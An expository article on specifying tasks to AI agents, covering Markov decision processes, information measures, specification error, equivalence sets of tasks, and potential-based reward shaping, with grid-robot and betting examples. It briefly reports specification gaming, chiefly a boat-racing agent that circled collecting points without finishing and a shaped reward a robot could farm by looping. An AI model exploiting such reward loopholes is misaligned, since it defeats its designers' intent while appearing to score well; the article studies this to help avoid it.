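# Specifying a Task to an AI Agent: The Minimum Information Needed and the Design of a Language That Carries It

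## Tasks, policies and information: the terms needed

Task specification is telling an AI system what its designer wants it to do. Some tasks are easy to describe precisely. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of picking out the CAPTCHA tiles that contain a traffic light. For many other tasks, the designer's intentions are hard to put into mathematical language, and a system that follows the description to the letter may still miss what the designer meant. Adding detail helps only up to a point, since nobody can describe the whole world to a machine. The problem is therefore to find the least information that settles what the system should do, and a language that lets the designer give that information without having to add more.

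*Prototypical Applications*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the information used by a wheeled robot that delivers parcels, mail and coffee around an office building. The designer specifies in advance what the robot's body can do, which objects it may meet, what people's requests mean, and perhaps a map. The designer also supplies the goals (what to deliver, and when) and the trade-offs between them, such as how much speed to give up for safety. The robot can gather the rest itself. It can detect a box in the corridor with its cameras and sonar, and learn over some weeks how slippery a shiny floor is and when a particular person asks for coffee.

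Which details the robot can ignore depends on what it is going to do. *Designing Agents*, another part of the same textbook, describes a delivery robot that plans in terms of rooms, corridors, doors and obstacles, and ignores its own size, the slippage of its wheels, the weight of the parcels and the political situation in Canada. It can always leave out Canadian politics, but its size may determine whether it gets stuck around a tight corner. A robot that keeps to the middle of the corridor may never need to consider its size.

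The designer also cannot accept every way of filling the gaps. If someone asks the robot to take all the trash to the garbage can, it could guarantee success by taking everything in the building there. *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (Dennis, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, describes the same range of relevance for a humanoid robot that has to cross a room. Friction and gravity are plainly relevant and the positions and colors of all the bicycles in France are not, while floor texture and humidity fall somewhere in between.

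The *designer* is the person who knows what should happen. The *true task* is what the designer wants done in the actual world, and the *specification* is the message the designer writes about it. An *optimizer* is a planning or learning procedure that takes the specification and returns a rule for behavior. It has no direct access to the true task. The *agent* carries out the rule. In the courier robot, the optimizer and the agent may well run on the same computer, but they do different jobs.

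### A robot on a grid

The office building can be reduced to a five-by-five grid of 25 cells. The robot starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner by a shortest path, which takes eight moves. One cell is forbidden, perhaps because the floor is wet, and it may be any of the 23 cells other than the start and the finish. The designer knows which cell is forbidden, and the optimizer knows everything except that. The 23 possible true tasks form the *domain*, the set of tasks that the designer's language has to cover.

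A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. On the grid it is the cell where the robot stands. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, here a move of one cell up, down, left or right.

A *Markov decision process* combines states and actions with a description of what follows from what. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, it consists of

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
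- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for that step.

Transitions on the grid are certain, so a move to the right puts the robot one cell to the right with probability 1. On a slippery floor that probability might be 0.9, with a 0.1 chance of staying put. Many versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards more than earlier ones. The grid does not need one because the trip ends at the far corner.

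The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). This is reasonable for the grid. It would fail for a robot whose battery runs down, since two robots in the same cell could have different prospects. The designer would then have to include the battery's charge in the state.

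The *reward function* expresses what the designer wants. For the grid, it can give −1 for every move and a further −100 for a move into the forbidden cell. Such a function, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, is a *Markov reward function*. Some texts write it as R(s, a), without the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* treats the two forms as interchangeable, which is correct for a planner with fixed transition probabilities because the planner can average the reward over the possible next states.

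A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation. An example is "Go right until you reach the edge, then go up." A policy may also include chance, such as having the agent toss a coin to choose between right and up.

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on expected total reward. Several policies can tie for the best total. The economics survey requires an optimal policy to do best from every state, and notes that one always exists when the states and actions are finite in number and later rewards count for less. Such a policy need not choose actions at random. For the grid, a policy only has to do best from the corner where the robot always starts. Suppose the forbidden cell is the one in the center. The right-then-up policy follows the edges and arrives after eight moves with a total of −8, so it is optimal, even though it would send a robot that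 began just left of the center onto the wet floor.

Optimality is often a stricter standard than people want. *Designing Agents* contrasts an optimal solution with a *satisficing* one, which is good enough by some stated criterion, such as taking out three items of trash.

### A bet with a safe option

The grid example involves no uncertainty once the optimizer has the location of the forbidden cell. The other running example, a small betting game that Dennis calls "pay to guess the bit", centers on uncertainty. The world is in one of two conditions, and the agent must choose among three actions without observing which condition holds.

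| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Action 3 | 9 | 9 |

Actions 1 and 2 are guesses. Action 3 is the safe choice and gives the agent 1 less than a correct guess. (Dennis writes C for the prize and I for the safe reward; 10 and 9 are convenient values.) World 1 has probability p and world 2 has probability 1 − p. The designer knows p, but the optimizer has only the table.

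The payoffs are *utilities*, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for the designer. The *expected utility* of an action is its average payoff, with each world weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = p × (payoff in world 1) + (1 − p) × (payoff in world 2).

If p is 0.7, action 1 has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, action 2 has 3, and action 3 has 9. There is only one state, so a policy here is a choice of action, and the optimal policy for this p is action 3.

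The optimizer lacks a different kind of information in each example. The forbidden cell reflects the designer's preference, while p is a fact about the world. Both belong to the true task, because an optimizer that is wrong about either can return a policy that serves the designer badly.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Comparing how much information two messages give the optimizer requires a unit. A *bit* is the information needed to identify one of two equally likely alternatives. Identifying one of n equally likely alternatives takes log₂ n bits. For example, if a parcel is equally likely to be for any of eight rooms, naming the room takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as three yes-or-no answers that each halve the number of remaining rooms.

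Usually the alternatives are not equally likely, and *entropy* covers that case. For an uncertain quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Suppose half of all parcels go to room A, a quarter to room B, and an eighth each to rooms C and D. The entropy of the destination is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four rooms were equally likely. A dispatcher who writes 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D uses 1.75 binary digits per parcel on average, the lowest average possible with a code that the robot can always decode.

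*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose the destination is one of four equally likely rooms, two on each floor, and the dispatcher names only the floor. The robot's uncertainty about the room falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message carries 1 bit of information about the destination. If the dispatcher adds the parcel's color, which is independent of the destination, the message gets longer but its mutual information with the destination is still 1 bit.

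*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses mutual information to set a lower bound on the length of a specification. In its model, the designer has a true reward function r* and encodes information about it in a message of k bits. The agent builds the reward function it will pursue, r̂, from that message alone. The message must therefore contain at least as many bits as the mutual information between the two reward functions, so k ≥ I(r*; r̂). The minimum message length rises with the amount of information the designer wants r̂ to carry about r*, whether the message is computer code or a file of human judgments.

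Entropy and mutual information do not measure the consequences of being wrong. For a courier robot, one bit about a parcel's color counts the same as one bit about which way the stairs are, even though only a mistake about the stairs could make the robot fall.

### Writing the problem and solving it

Dennis describes using AI on real problems as two steps. First, a person translates the vague real problem into an explicit one, such as a Markov decision process with every number filled in. Then a computer solves the explicit problem. The first step is over when the only difficulty left is computation. For the grid, the first step means writing down the cells, the moves and the rewards, including the penalty for the right cell, and the second means running a path-finding algorithm for a fraction of a second. *Designing Agents* divides the process into four steps, of which only the third is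 computation: deciding what would count as a solution, representing the task, computing an output, and interpreting the output as a solution.

Dennis argues that for decades computer scientists could take the first step, stating the problem, for granted, because there were plenty of important problems that people could state easily and machines could not yet solve. In his 2022 thesis, he already saw this changing. Computation was getting cheaper, and people were applying it to more ambitious ends, which meant putting ideas like fairness, privacy and safety into a form that a machine could optimize. He calls the resulting difficulty a "specification bottleneck" and treats the choice of what to write down as a formal problem. Agrawal (2022), in *The Task Specification Problem*, came to a similar view from robotics. He argues that the main obstacle to a robot butler is how people transfer their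 knowledge to the robot, ahead of both the learning algorithms and the hardware.

A bottleneck here means whatever step is still slow, and it can be much shorter than the one it replaces. Software verification is an example. A programmer can write a formal specification of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the program always does it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) cites the seL4 operating-system kernel, which as of 2009 had 8,700 lines of code and had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. When a proof takes this much work, it is the bottleneck. Kleppmann expected language models to automate such proofs within a few years, after which the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. He added that writing the specification is far quicker than writing the proof by hand.

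Ambiguity in a request can also be easy to overlook. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Programs for both readings run without errors, and only the person who made the request can say which is right.

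The best figures come from mathematics, where one might have expected the problems to be explicit already. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of the problems that Paul Erdős posed, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated them so unclearly that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues, whose *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) describes the effort, ran an AI agent on the 700 problems then marked open. Human graders could give a definite verdict on 200 of its answers:

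| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a flawed or misread version of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, and for the intended problem | 13 |

Most of the 50 arose because nobody had told the agent the conventions for technical terms that the website explains. Others came from transcription errors, and in one case Erdős's own published wording was at fault.

Solving the problems was clearly still hard, with 137 wrong answers. But when a valid proof was worthless, the usual reason was the problem statement. The 50 are probably not a fair sample of the 700, since a misread problem is often an easy one, and an agent that tries everything will solve the easy ones first. This is awkward for designers because a capable solver tends to find the places where a problem is loosely worded.

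Solvers have improved a great deal since then. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that by August 2026 AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Erdős, and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The paper's benchmark separates checking the question from checking the answer. It consists of 68 conjectures written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a proof. Where Erdős had left several candidate questions, Bloom chose the one that best matched the spirit of the problem. Software translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original. A program can then accept or reject a proof without a mathematician's help. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this division of labor generally, with the verifier checking the answer and the human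 checking the question.

The checking program does not help with the human's half. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier proof-search agent that worked on Erdős problem 741, part of which depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the statement is still open for lower density.

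## What a specification language has to achieve

A designer who writes a specification picks one message out of many possible ones. Dennis treats this choice as a decision problem, the *specification design problem*, and describes it with six items, ⟨A, Θ, U, w, X, opt⟩:

- A is the set of actions. An action can be as large as a whole route across the grid.
- Θ is the set of unknown parameters, meaning the possible values of whatever the optimizer does not know in advance. In the bet, Θ has two members, world 1 and world 2.
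- U(a, θ) is the utility to the designer of action a when the parameters have the value θ.
- w is the true probability distribution over Θ. In the bet, it amounts to the number p.
- X is the set of available specifications.
- opt is the optimizer, a function that turns each specification in X into a policy.

The designer and the optimizer both know A, Θ, U, X and opt, but only the designer knows w. The designer can therefore work out which policy each specification would produce, and picks the specification whose policy has the highest expected utility under w.

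Since the optimizer already has U, any preference it lacks must be represented in Θ. On the grid, θ is the forbidden cell, and U(route, θ) is −8 for a shortest route that avoids that cell and −108 for one that crosses it. The true distribution then assigns probability 1 to one of the 23 cells.

The *specification error* of a specification P is the expected utility that the designer loses because the optimizer solved P and not the true task:

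SE(P, w) = E[U(π*, θ)] − E[U(π_P, θ)], with θ drawn from w.

Here π* is the best policy for the true task and π_P is the policy that opt returns for P. The error is never negative, because no policy does better than π* on the true task. The first term does not depend on P, so minimizing the error is the same as maximizing the designer's expected utility.

Suppose p is 0.7 in the bet, so the best choice is the safe action, worth 9. If the specification gives p as 0.95, the optimizer calculates an expected utility of 9.5 for action 1 and chooses it. The true expected utility of action 1 is 7, so the specification error is 2. If the specification gives p as 0.6, the value is still wrong, but the optimizer chooses the safe action and the error is zero.

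Dennis's argument depends on cases like this one existing. He considers George Box's remark that all models are wrong together with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If both always held, every specification would be wrong and solving it would always lead to a bad result. He concludes that Goodhart's law describes a tendency that a careful designer can sometimes overcome.

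A specification can also omit nearly everything and still have no error. In Dennis's example, a car's brakes fail on a hill. The driver can steer into a wall after 200 meters or another after 800, and there is a cliff at the bottom. Nobody has stated the car's speed or the damage either crash would do. But the car keeps speeding up, so the first wall is the better choice whatever the missing numbers are.

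The formula gives people something definite to argue about when they compare ways of writing problems down. In a *robust Markov decision process*, for example, the designer gives a range of transition probabilities and the planner prepares for the worst case within it. Its supporters worry about small errors in the probabilities, and its critics about the added caution. Dennis thinks such disputes drag on because a specification usually serves as the definition of success, which leaves nothing to judge it by. Specification error judges it by the designer's own utility. (He leaves out everyone else whom the system affects, as a simplification.)

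Dennis's formalism has a forerunner in *optimal reward design*, where a designer looks for the reward function that makes the agent behave best, even if it differs from what the designer values. He also lets the designer choose the description of the environment and the decision rule.

### The comparison with JPEG

Dennis compares a specification to a JPEG file. A JPEG encoder discards fine detail that people barely notice, and the decoder fills in something that looks much the same. Likewise, the designer leaves out most of the facts about a task, and the optimizer fills the gaps. In both cases, the compression is good if it has the desired effect, however much is missing.

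The comparison with JPEG fits poorly at the output, because an optimizer returns a policy and never has to reconstruct the task, whereas a JPEG decoder returns a picture that can be compared with the original. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) gives a closer model, in which a compression is good enough if it preserves the best action. The coarsest such compression merges all situations with the same best action. For example, a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog could share one file if the viewer would respond to both in the same way.

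Knowing what to discard is also harder for a task than for an image. JPEG's designers could determine in advance which details the eye tends to miss and build that into every encoder and decoder. Nobody has a similar list of details that can be left out for tasks in general. Even the delivery robot's size matters on some routes but not on others.

An optimizer also fills gaps differently from a decoder, searching for whatever scores highest instead of following a fixed recipe. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system circled, hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the race. In the specification design problem, the designer knows opt and would have predicted this, but the real designers did not.

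Finally, a JPEG encoder starts with the complete picture, whereas a person writing a request often knows only part of w. *Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely with ordinary language, points out that people often discover what they want by trial and error, refining a request after they see the result.

### Claims and gaps

So far, a specification could be any code that the optimizer accepts, which means it could be useful or useless but not false. For example, if the word "banana" made the optimizer return the right-then-up route, "banana" would be a good specification for a robot whose forbidden cell is in the center.

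Dennis therefore adds *grounding*, a function that maps each specification to a list of claims. A *feature* is anything that the true distribution determines, such as the value of p, the column of the forbidden cell or the average speed of the car. A *claim* pairs a feature with a value:

ground(P) = (f₁, z₁), (f₂, z₂), …, (fₙ, zₙ).

If the forbidden cell is in the center of the grid, the claim (column, 3) is true but doesn't specify the row, and the claim (row, 5) is false. Grounding makes it possible to separate specification error into error from false claims and error from missing ones.

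Dennis assumes that the match is one-to-one, so every list of claims belongs to exactly one specification. The assumption is convenient, but claims can contradict each other. For example, a designer could claim that the forbidden cell is in column 3 and also that it is in the bottom right corner. No task fits both claims, so either the language has to exclude that combination or the optimizer needs a rule for handling it.

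The optimizer also needs a rule for features that the designer does not mention. One optimizer might treat every possible value as equally likely, and another might plan for the worst one. If the designer omits how slippery the floor is, the first may send the courier robot along at a moderate speed and the second may have it crawl, even though the designer gave both the same claims.

Contract law has long dealt with incomplete specifications. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably do not intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but this seemingly complete contract includes neither exception. People leave contracts incomplete because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting takes time and money, because a court could not verify some of the facts,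 or because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in reward functions are just as routine, and that AI researchers should look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

The parallel with contracts explains why gaps exist better than it explains who fills them. Unlike a pea farmer, who already knows that a hurricane can delay a delivery, an optimizer can account for the delay only if somebody has built that knowledge in.

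Some gaps don't need to be filled. *Position* separates cases where the speaker does not care from cases where the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to infer it. "Bring coffee in any cup" is usually the first kind. The request to remove duplicates from a list is the second kind if the speaker wants one particular reading. The wording alone may not show which kind a request is.

### From choosing a sentence to choosing a language

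In the specification design problem, the designer only picks a sentence. The set of available sentences, X, and the way the optimizer reads them, opt, are fixed. The larger problem, which can be called the *specification language design problem*, is to choose X and opt together for a given domain of possible true tasks, so that the designer can do well whichever task turns out to be the true one. Dennis's closing chapter suggests work of this sort, on specifications that "specify only the critical pieces of information", without giving it that name.

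*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) presents a language in which each sentence is a logical formula that is either true or false of a *rollout*, the record of states and actions on one run. The designer can join two tasks with "then" or "or", as in "collect the mail, then go to the kitchen." The optimizer looks for the policy most likely to make the formula true. All successful runs count equally, so a designer who prefers a quick delivery to a slow one has to write a deadline into the formula.

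*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) presents a language whose sentences specify a task without describing the environment. Software combines a sentence with a Markov decision process for a particular environment, such as a building, producing another Markov decision process that an ordinary planner can solve. Maximizing reward in this new process maximizes the probability of satisfying the sentence. The designer can therefore reuse the sentence in a different building, where a list of rewards for particular cells would be useless.

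A language for a given domain should pass four tests:

1. Every task in the domain has a sentence with zero specification error.
2. No sentence draws a distinction that changes no behavior. In other words, no two sentences produce the same policy.
3. The designer can find the right sentence.
4. The optimizer can solve it.

According to *Designing Agents*, a good representation language is a compromise between being rich enough for the task and being compact and natural. A good specification language involves the same compromise, as four languages for the grid show.

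| Language | Sentences | Zero error on every task? | Different route for every sentence? | Designer's work | Optimizer's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the forbidden cell | 23 | Yes | No | Look at the floor | Find a route |
| Name a pair of edges that is clear | 2 | Yes | Yes | Check a route | Follow the edges |
| List all eight moves | 70 | Yes | Yes | Plan the route | None |
| "Do what I want" | 1 | No | Yes | None | Return a fixed route |

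The last language fails the first test because opt depends only on the sentence, so a given sentence produces the same policy whichever task the designer has in mind. Any shortest route passes through seven cells between the start and the finish, so a fixed route is right for 16 of the 23 tasks, and the designer loses 100 in the other seven.

Listing all the moves passes the first test, but the designer then has to work out the moves, which is the optimizer's job. A designer can nearly always specify a task this way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that for any deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random, there is an environment with a goal for which only that policy is optimal. On the grid, a crude version would subtract a point for every departure from a listed route. So being able to express every task in a domain is weak evidence that a language is good,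 because the language may only be a roundabout way of naming policies.

The test of finding the right sentence matters for people who know what they want but not how to get it, and for them it is hard. *Specification Engineering*, the report of a Dagstuhl seminar on software development, calls producing good specifications a longstanding problem. The specification design problem, if taken literally, makes the test trivial, because a designer who knows w and can compute opt(P) for every P can try every sentence. But that designer could have computed the best policy without an optimizer.

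The two-sentence language looks best in the table and is probably the best one for the grid. In a building with hundreds of wet patches, though, its designer would have to find a clear route before choosing a sentence. A designer who listed the patches instead would have more to write, but would only need to look at the floor.

A language with no spare distinctions is also fragile. Suppose the forbidden cell is on the bottom edge. In the two-sentence language, a designer who picks the wrong sentence sends the robot through that cell. With 23 sentences, a designer who mistakenly names the next cell along the same edge still sends the robot the other way, so it avoids the forbidden cell. *Position* notes that, in general, redundancy looks wasteful but can reduce errors when the channel is noisy, a result that goes back to the information theorist Claude Shannon.

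Whether a distinction is idle depends on the domain. If the robot may start from any cell, knowing that two edges are clear is no longer enough, and the exact position of the forbidden cell matters again. A designer who expects the domain to grow has a reason to keep distinctions that are idle now.

The last two tests conflict most in practice. Dennis observes that reward functions, probability distributions and linear programs have good algorithms but are far from how people describe problems in conversation, so the designer has to translate. He compares this to a fighter jet built to be so maneuverable that no human pilot could react fast enough to fly it. Engineers give up some theoretical performance so that a pilot can control the plane. He wants AI researchers to accept a similar loss and design algorithms around specifications that people can write.

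How closely the optimizer approaches the best achievable score also affects which sentences in the specification language are safe. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it is often enough to compute a policy within some small ε of that score. But the score comes from the written specification, so ε does not limit the designer's actual loss. Suppose the designer loses 100 if the robot enters the forbidden cell but writes a penalty of only 0.01. Avoiding the cell scores −8 and entering it scores −8.01, so an exact optimizer still avoids it and the specification error is zero. An optimizer that accepts any policy within 0.1 of the best score may send the robot through the cell.

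## Finding which task descriptions call for the same behaviour

A designer can leave out any fact that does not change what the agent should do. To find such facts, start from a policy and collect every task in the domain for which it is optimal. This collection is the policy's *specification equivalence set*. For a policy π and a domain D,

E(π) = {w in D : EU(π, w) ≥ EU(π′, w) for every policy π′}.

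If a specification shows that the true task is in E(π), the optimizer can return π with zero specification error, even though the specification doesn't determine which of those tasks is the true one or how much utility the designer will get. A specification is therefore detailed enough when a single equivalence set contains every task that fits it.

### The sets in the bet

The actions in the bet have expected utilities of 10p, 10(1 − p) and 9. Action 1 is at least as good as the safe action when 10p ≥ 9, which means p ≥ 0.9, and at such values it also beats action 2. The same calculation for the other actions gives these sets:

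| Policy | Expected utility | Equivalence set |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10p | p ≥ 0.9 |
| Action 2 | 10(1 − p) | p ≤ 0.1 |
| Action 3 (safe) | 9 | 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.9 |

There are infinitely many possible values of p, but three messages are enough to get the best action every time. The thresholds depend on the payoffs. With a prize of C and a safe reward of I, action 1 is optimal from p = I/C upward, as long as I is at least half of C. If I is less than half of C, the safe action is never optimal, and the sets for the two guesses meet at p = 0.5.

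The message "world 1 is more likely than world 2" is not enough, because it fits both p = 0.6 and p = 0.95, which call for different actions. A precise number can also be insufficient. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* describes a system that holds a belief with confidence 0.90 and must act on it, verify it or abstain. If the belief comes from a clean source, acting is worth 0.50 and verifying 0.35. If the source is fragile, acting is worth −0.10 and verifying is still worth 0.35. Because the confidence is the same in both cases, the message needs one more word, "clean" or "fragile", to determine the best action.

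Randomizing policies add nothing to the list. Tossing a coin between action 1 and the safe action is optimal only at p = 0.9, where both actions are already optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that no task has a randomizing policy as its only optimal policy.

### Why the sets have flat sides

Each set in the bet is an unbroken interval, for a reason that also holds with more than two worlds. Write the probabilities of the worlds as a list w = (p, 1 − p), and a policy's payoffs in those worlds as a list u. Action 1 has u = (10, 0) and the safe action has u = (9, 9). As Dennis points out, the policy's expected utility is the dot product of the two lists:

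EU = w · u = p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂.

So π is at least as good as π′ exactly when w · (u_π − u_π′) ≥ 0. This inequality is linear in w, so its boundary is a point when there are two worlds, a line when there are three and a plane when there are four. The equivalence set of π is the region where the inequality holds for every π′.

Suppose a parcel is in one of three rooms, and the agent can again either guess for a prize of 10 or take a safe 9. The possible probability distributions form a triangle, with certainty about one room at each corner. The safe action's set is the triangle with its three tips cut off, and each tip is the set for guessing the room at that corner.

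The region where a policy is optimal has flat sides and no dents, so a policy that is optimal at two points is also optimal everywhere on the line between them. A designer who knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.8 can therefore check just those two values. The safe action is optimal at both, so it is optimal for every value in between.

Dennis gets the same answer by plotting each policy at the point given by its payoffs, which puts the three actions at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 9). If a line perpendicular to the direction (p, 1 − p) slides outward, the last point it touches is the optimal action for that p. The safe action has the widest set because its point, (9, 9), sticks out so far that the line touches it last over a wide range of slopes.

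### Ties

At p = 0.9, action 1 and the safe action are both optimal, so the task belongs to both actions' equivalence sets. These sets therefore cover the domain but overlap, and sharing an optimal policy is not transitive. The task at p = 0.95 shares action 1 with the task at 0.9, which shares the safe action with the task at 0.5, but the tasks at 0.95 and 0.5 have no optimal action in common.

*Support sufficiency* uses a fixed rule for breaking ties, so each situation has exactly one designated action and the parts are separate. The choice of rule hardly matters in the bet, where ties occur at only two values of p, but it matters a great deal on the grid. With the center cell forbidden, for example, 34 of the 70 shortest routes avoid it, and all 34 tie.

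No single route works for all 23 tasks, because each one fails for the seven tasks whose forbidden cell lies on it. Two routes that meet only at their ends, such as right-then-up and up-then-right, are enough, because a forbidden cell can lie on at most one of them. In this example, each route works for 16 tasks, and both work for the nine whose forbidden cell is an inner cell.

Now suppose the optimizer breaks ties by writing each route as a string of R's and U's and returning the first clear one in alphabetical order. It returns right-then-up for 16 tasks. It returns a different route for each of the other seven, because each route follows right-then-up for as long as it can while still avoiding the blocked cell. A stricter rule would group two tasks only if exactly the same routes are clear in both. No tasks would then be grouped together, because no two cells block the same set of routes.

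| How the tasks are grouped | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| By two routes that meet only at their ends | 2 |
| By the first clear route in alphabetical order | 8 |
| By the complete set of clear routes | 23 |

A designer who wants a short list of messages should therefore choose the tie-breaking rule with the domain in mind. Finding the fewest policies whose sets cover a domain is a *set cover problem*, which is hard for large domains. A common shortcut repeatedly picks the policy that covers the most remaining tasks, but it can pick more policies than necessary, even on the grid. If its first route leaves the start to the right and enters the finish from the left, every other route either shares a cell with it right away or has to cross it later, so the shortcut selects three routes.

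Comparing tasks in pairs does not solve the problem either. After two moves, the robot is always in one of three cells. If three tasks each forbid a different one of these cells, any two of them share an allowed route through the cell that neither forbids, but no route is allowed in all three.

### When the reward is unknown

The same idea applies when the optimizer is given the environment but not the reward function. Sets of this kind go back to a 1966 paper by Smallwood on Markov decision processes. They later became useful in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Many reward functions explain the same behavior, so the method can at best identify the right group of them. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) calls the set of rewards for which a policy is optimal its *behavioral equivalence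 class*. This is the policy's specification equivalence set when the domain consists of reward functions in one fixed environment.

Brown and Niekum describe a reward by weights on features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features (such as whether the floor is wet) and w now lists the weights. Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which weights make a policy π optimal. For every state s and every action b, they must satisfy

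w · (μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, b) is the expected discounted amount of each feature if the agent takes action b in state s and then follows π. The left side is the loss from departing from π for one step. π is optimal exactly when no one-step departure brings a gain. In that case longer departures bring no gain either, because we can undo them one step at a time, starting with the last, without lowering the total.

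This test makes the computation feasible because it requires only 75 inequalities, three for each of the 25 cells. With four actions available in each cell, there are about 10¹⁵ policies that don't use chance, too many to compare with π one by one.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the inequalities with a six-cell grid of white and grey cells. In a version with easy numbers, there are two rows of three cells and no discounting. The goal is at the top left, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. Suppose the policy sends an agent that starts at the top right the long way around, through three white cells, to avoid the single grey one. For this to be optimal, the grey weight can be at most three times the white weight. If white is −1, then grey must be −3 or lower. (White cannot be positive, or the agent would do better to stay away from the goal.)

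Suppose instead that someone sees only one run, which starts at the bottom right and goes along the bottom row. A route of the same length went through the grey cell, so this run shows only that grey is no better than white. The observer might conclude that both colours have a reward of −1, and would then go through the grey cell when starting from the top right. As Brown and Niekum note, a run from the top right would have been as informative as the whole policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same classes to measure how well a robot's demonstrations convey its reward to a person.

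One problem with using these classes for specification is that the inequalities require π to be best from every state, whereas the designer of the courier robot cares only about trips from the corner. When the center is forbidden, right-then-up fails the test because it isn't best from the cell left of the center, even though the robot never goes there. The designer's own equivalence set is larger because it combines the classes of all policies that take the same route from the corner, whatever they do elsewhere.

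Naming one reward from the class is also riskier than naming the class itself. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities for every policy, so it gives the optimizer no guidance. Rewards on the boundary of the class have a milder form of the same problem. In the six-cell grid, setting white to −1 and grey to exactly −3 makes the two routes tie, and the optimizer may pick the grey one even if the true weight of grey is −50. A designer who has to name one reward should choose it from well inside the class.

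Ties can also make an earlier teaching algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes stop too early. The algorithm measures how much a learner still doesn't know by the volume of the region of possible weights. Brown and Niekum show that if the learner sees two different optimal actions in the same state, the two inequalities combine into an equation, which flattens the region and reduces its volume to zero. The algorithm then stops as if the learner knew everything, although infinitely many rewards, with different optimal policies, may still fit.

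### Changes to a reward that leave optimal policies alone

Some changes to a reward function leave the ranking of all policies unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change, because it multiplies every policy's total by that number. The designer of the grid can therefore use rewards of −1 and −100 or −5 and −500 and get the same ranking.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

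R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, and the later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and its first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's total from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies is unchanged. If the task ends at some point, as on the grid, the proof needs Φ to be zero in the final state.

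On the grid, Φ could be minus the number of moves still to go. A move toward the finish then scores −1 + 1 = 0 and a move away scores −1 − 1 = −2. The best routes are still the best, but a robot that learns by trial and error now finds out after each move whether it was a good one. A careless bonus can change which behaviour is best. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the finish and subtracts nothing for moves away, the robot gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it can keep gaining 1 per round trip without ever reaching the finish.

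Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour if the task never ends and later rewards count for less, because this is potential shaping with the same Φ everywhere. On the grid, however, adding 2 to each move makes every move worth +1, so the robot should put off arriving for as long as possible.

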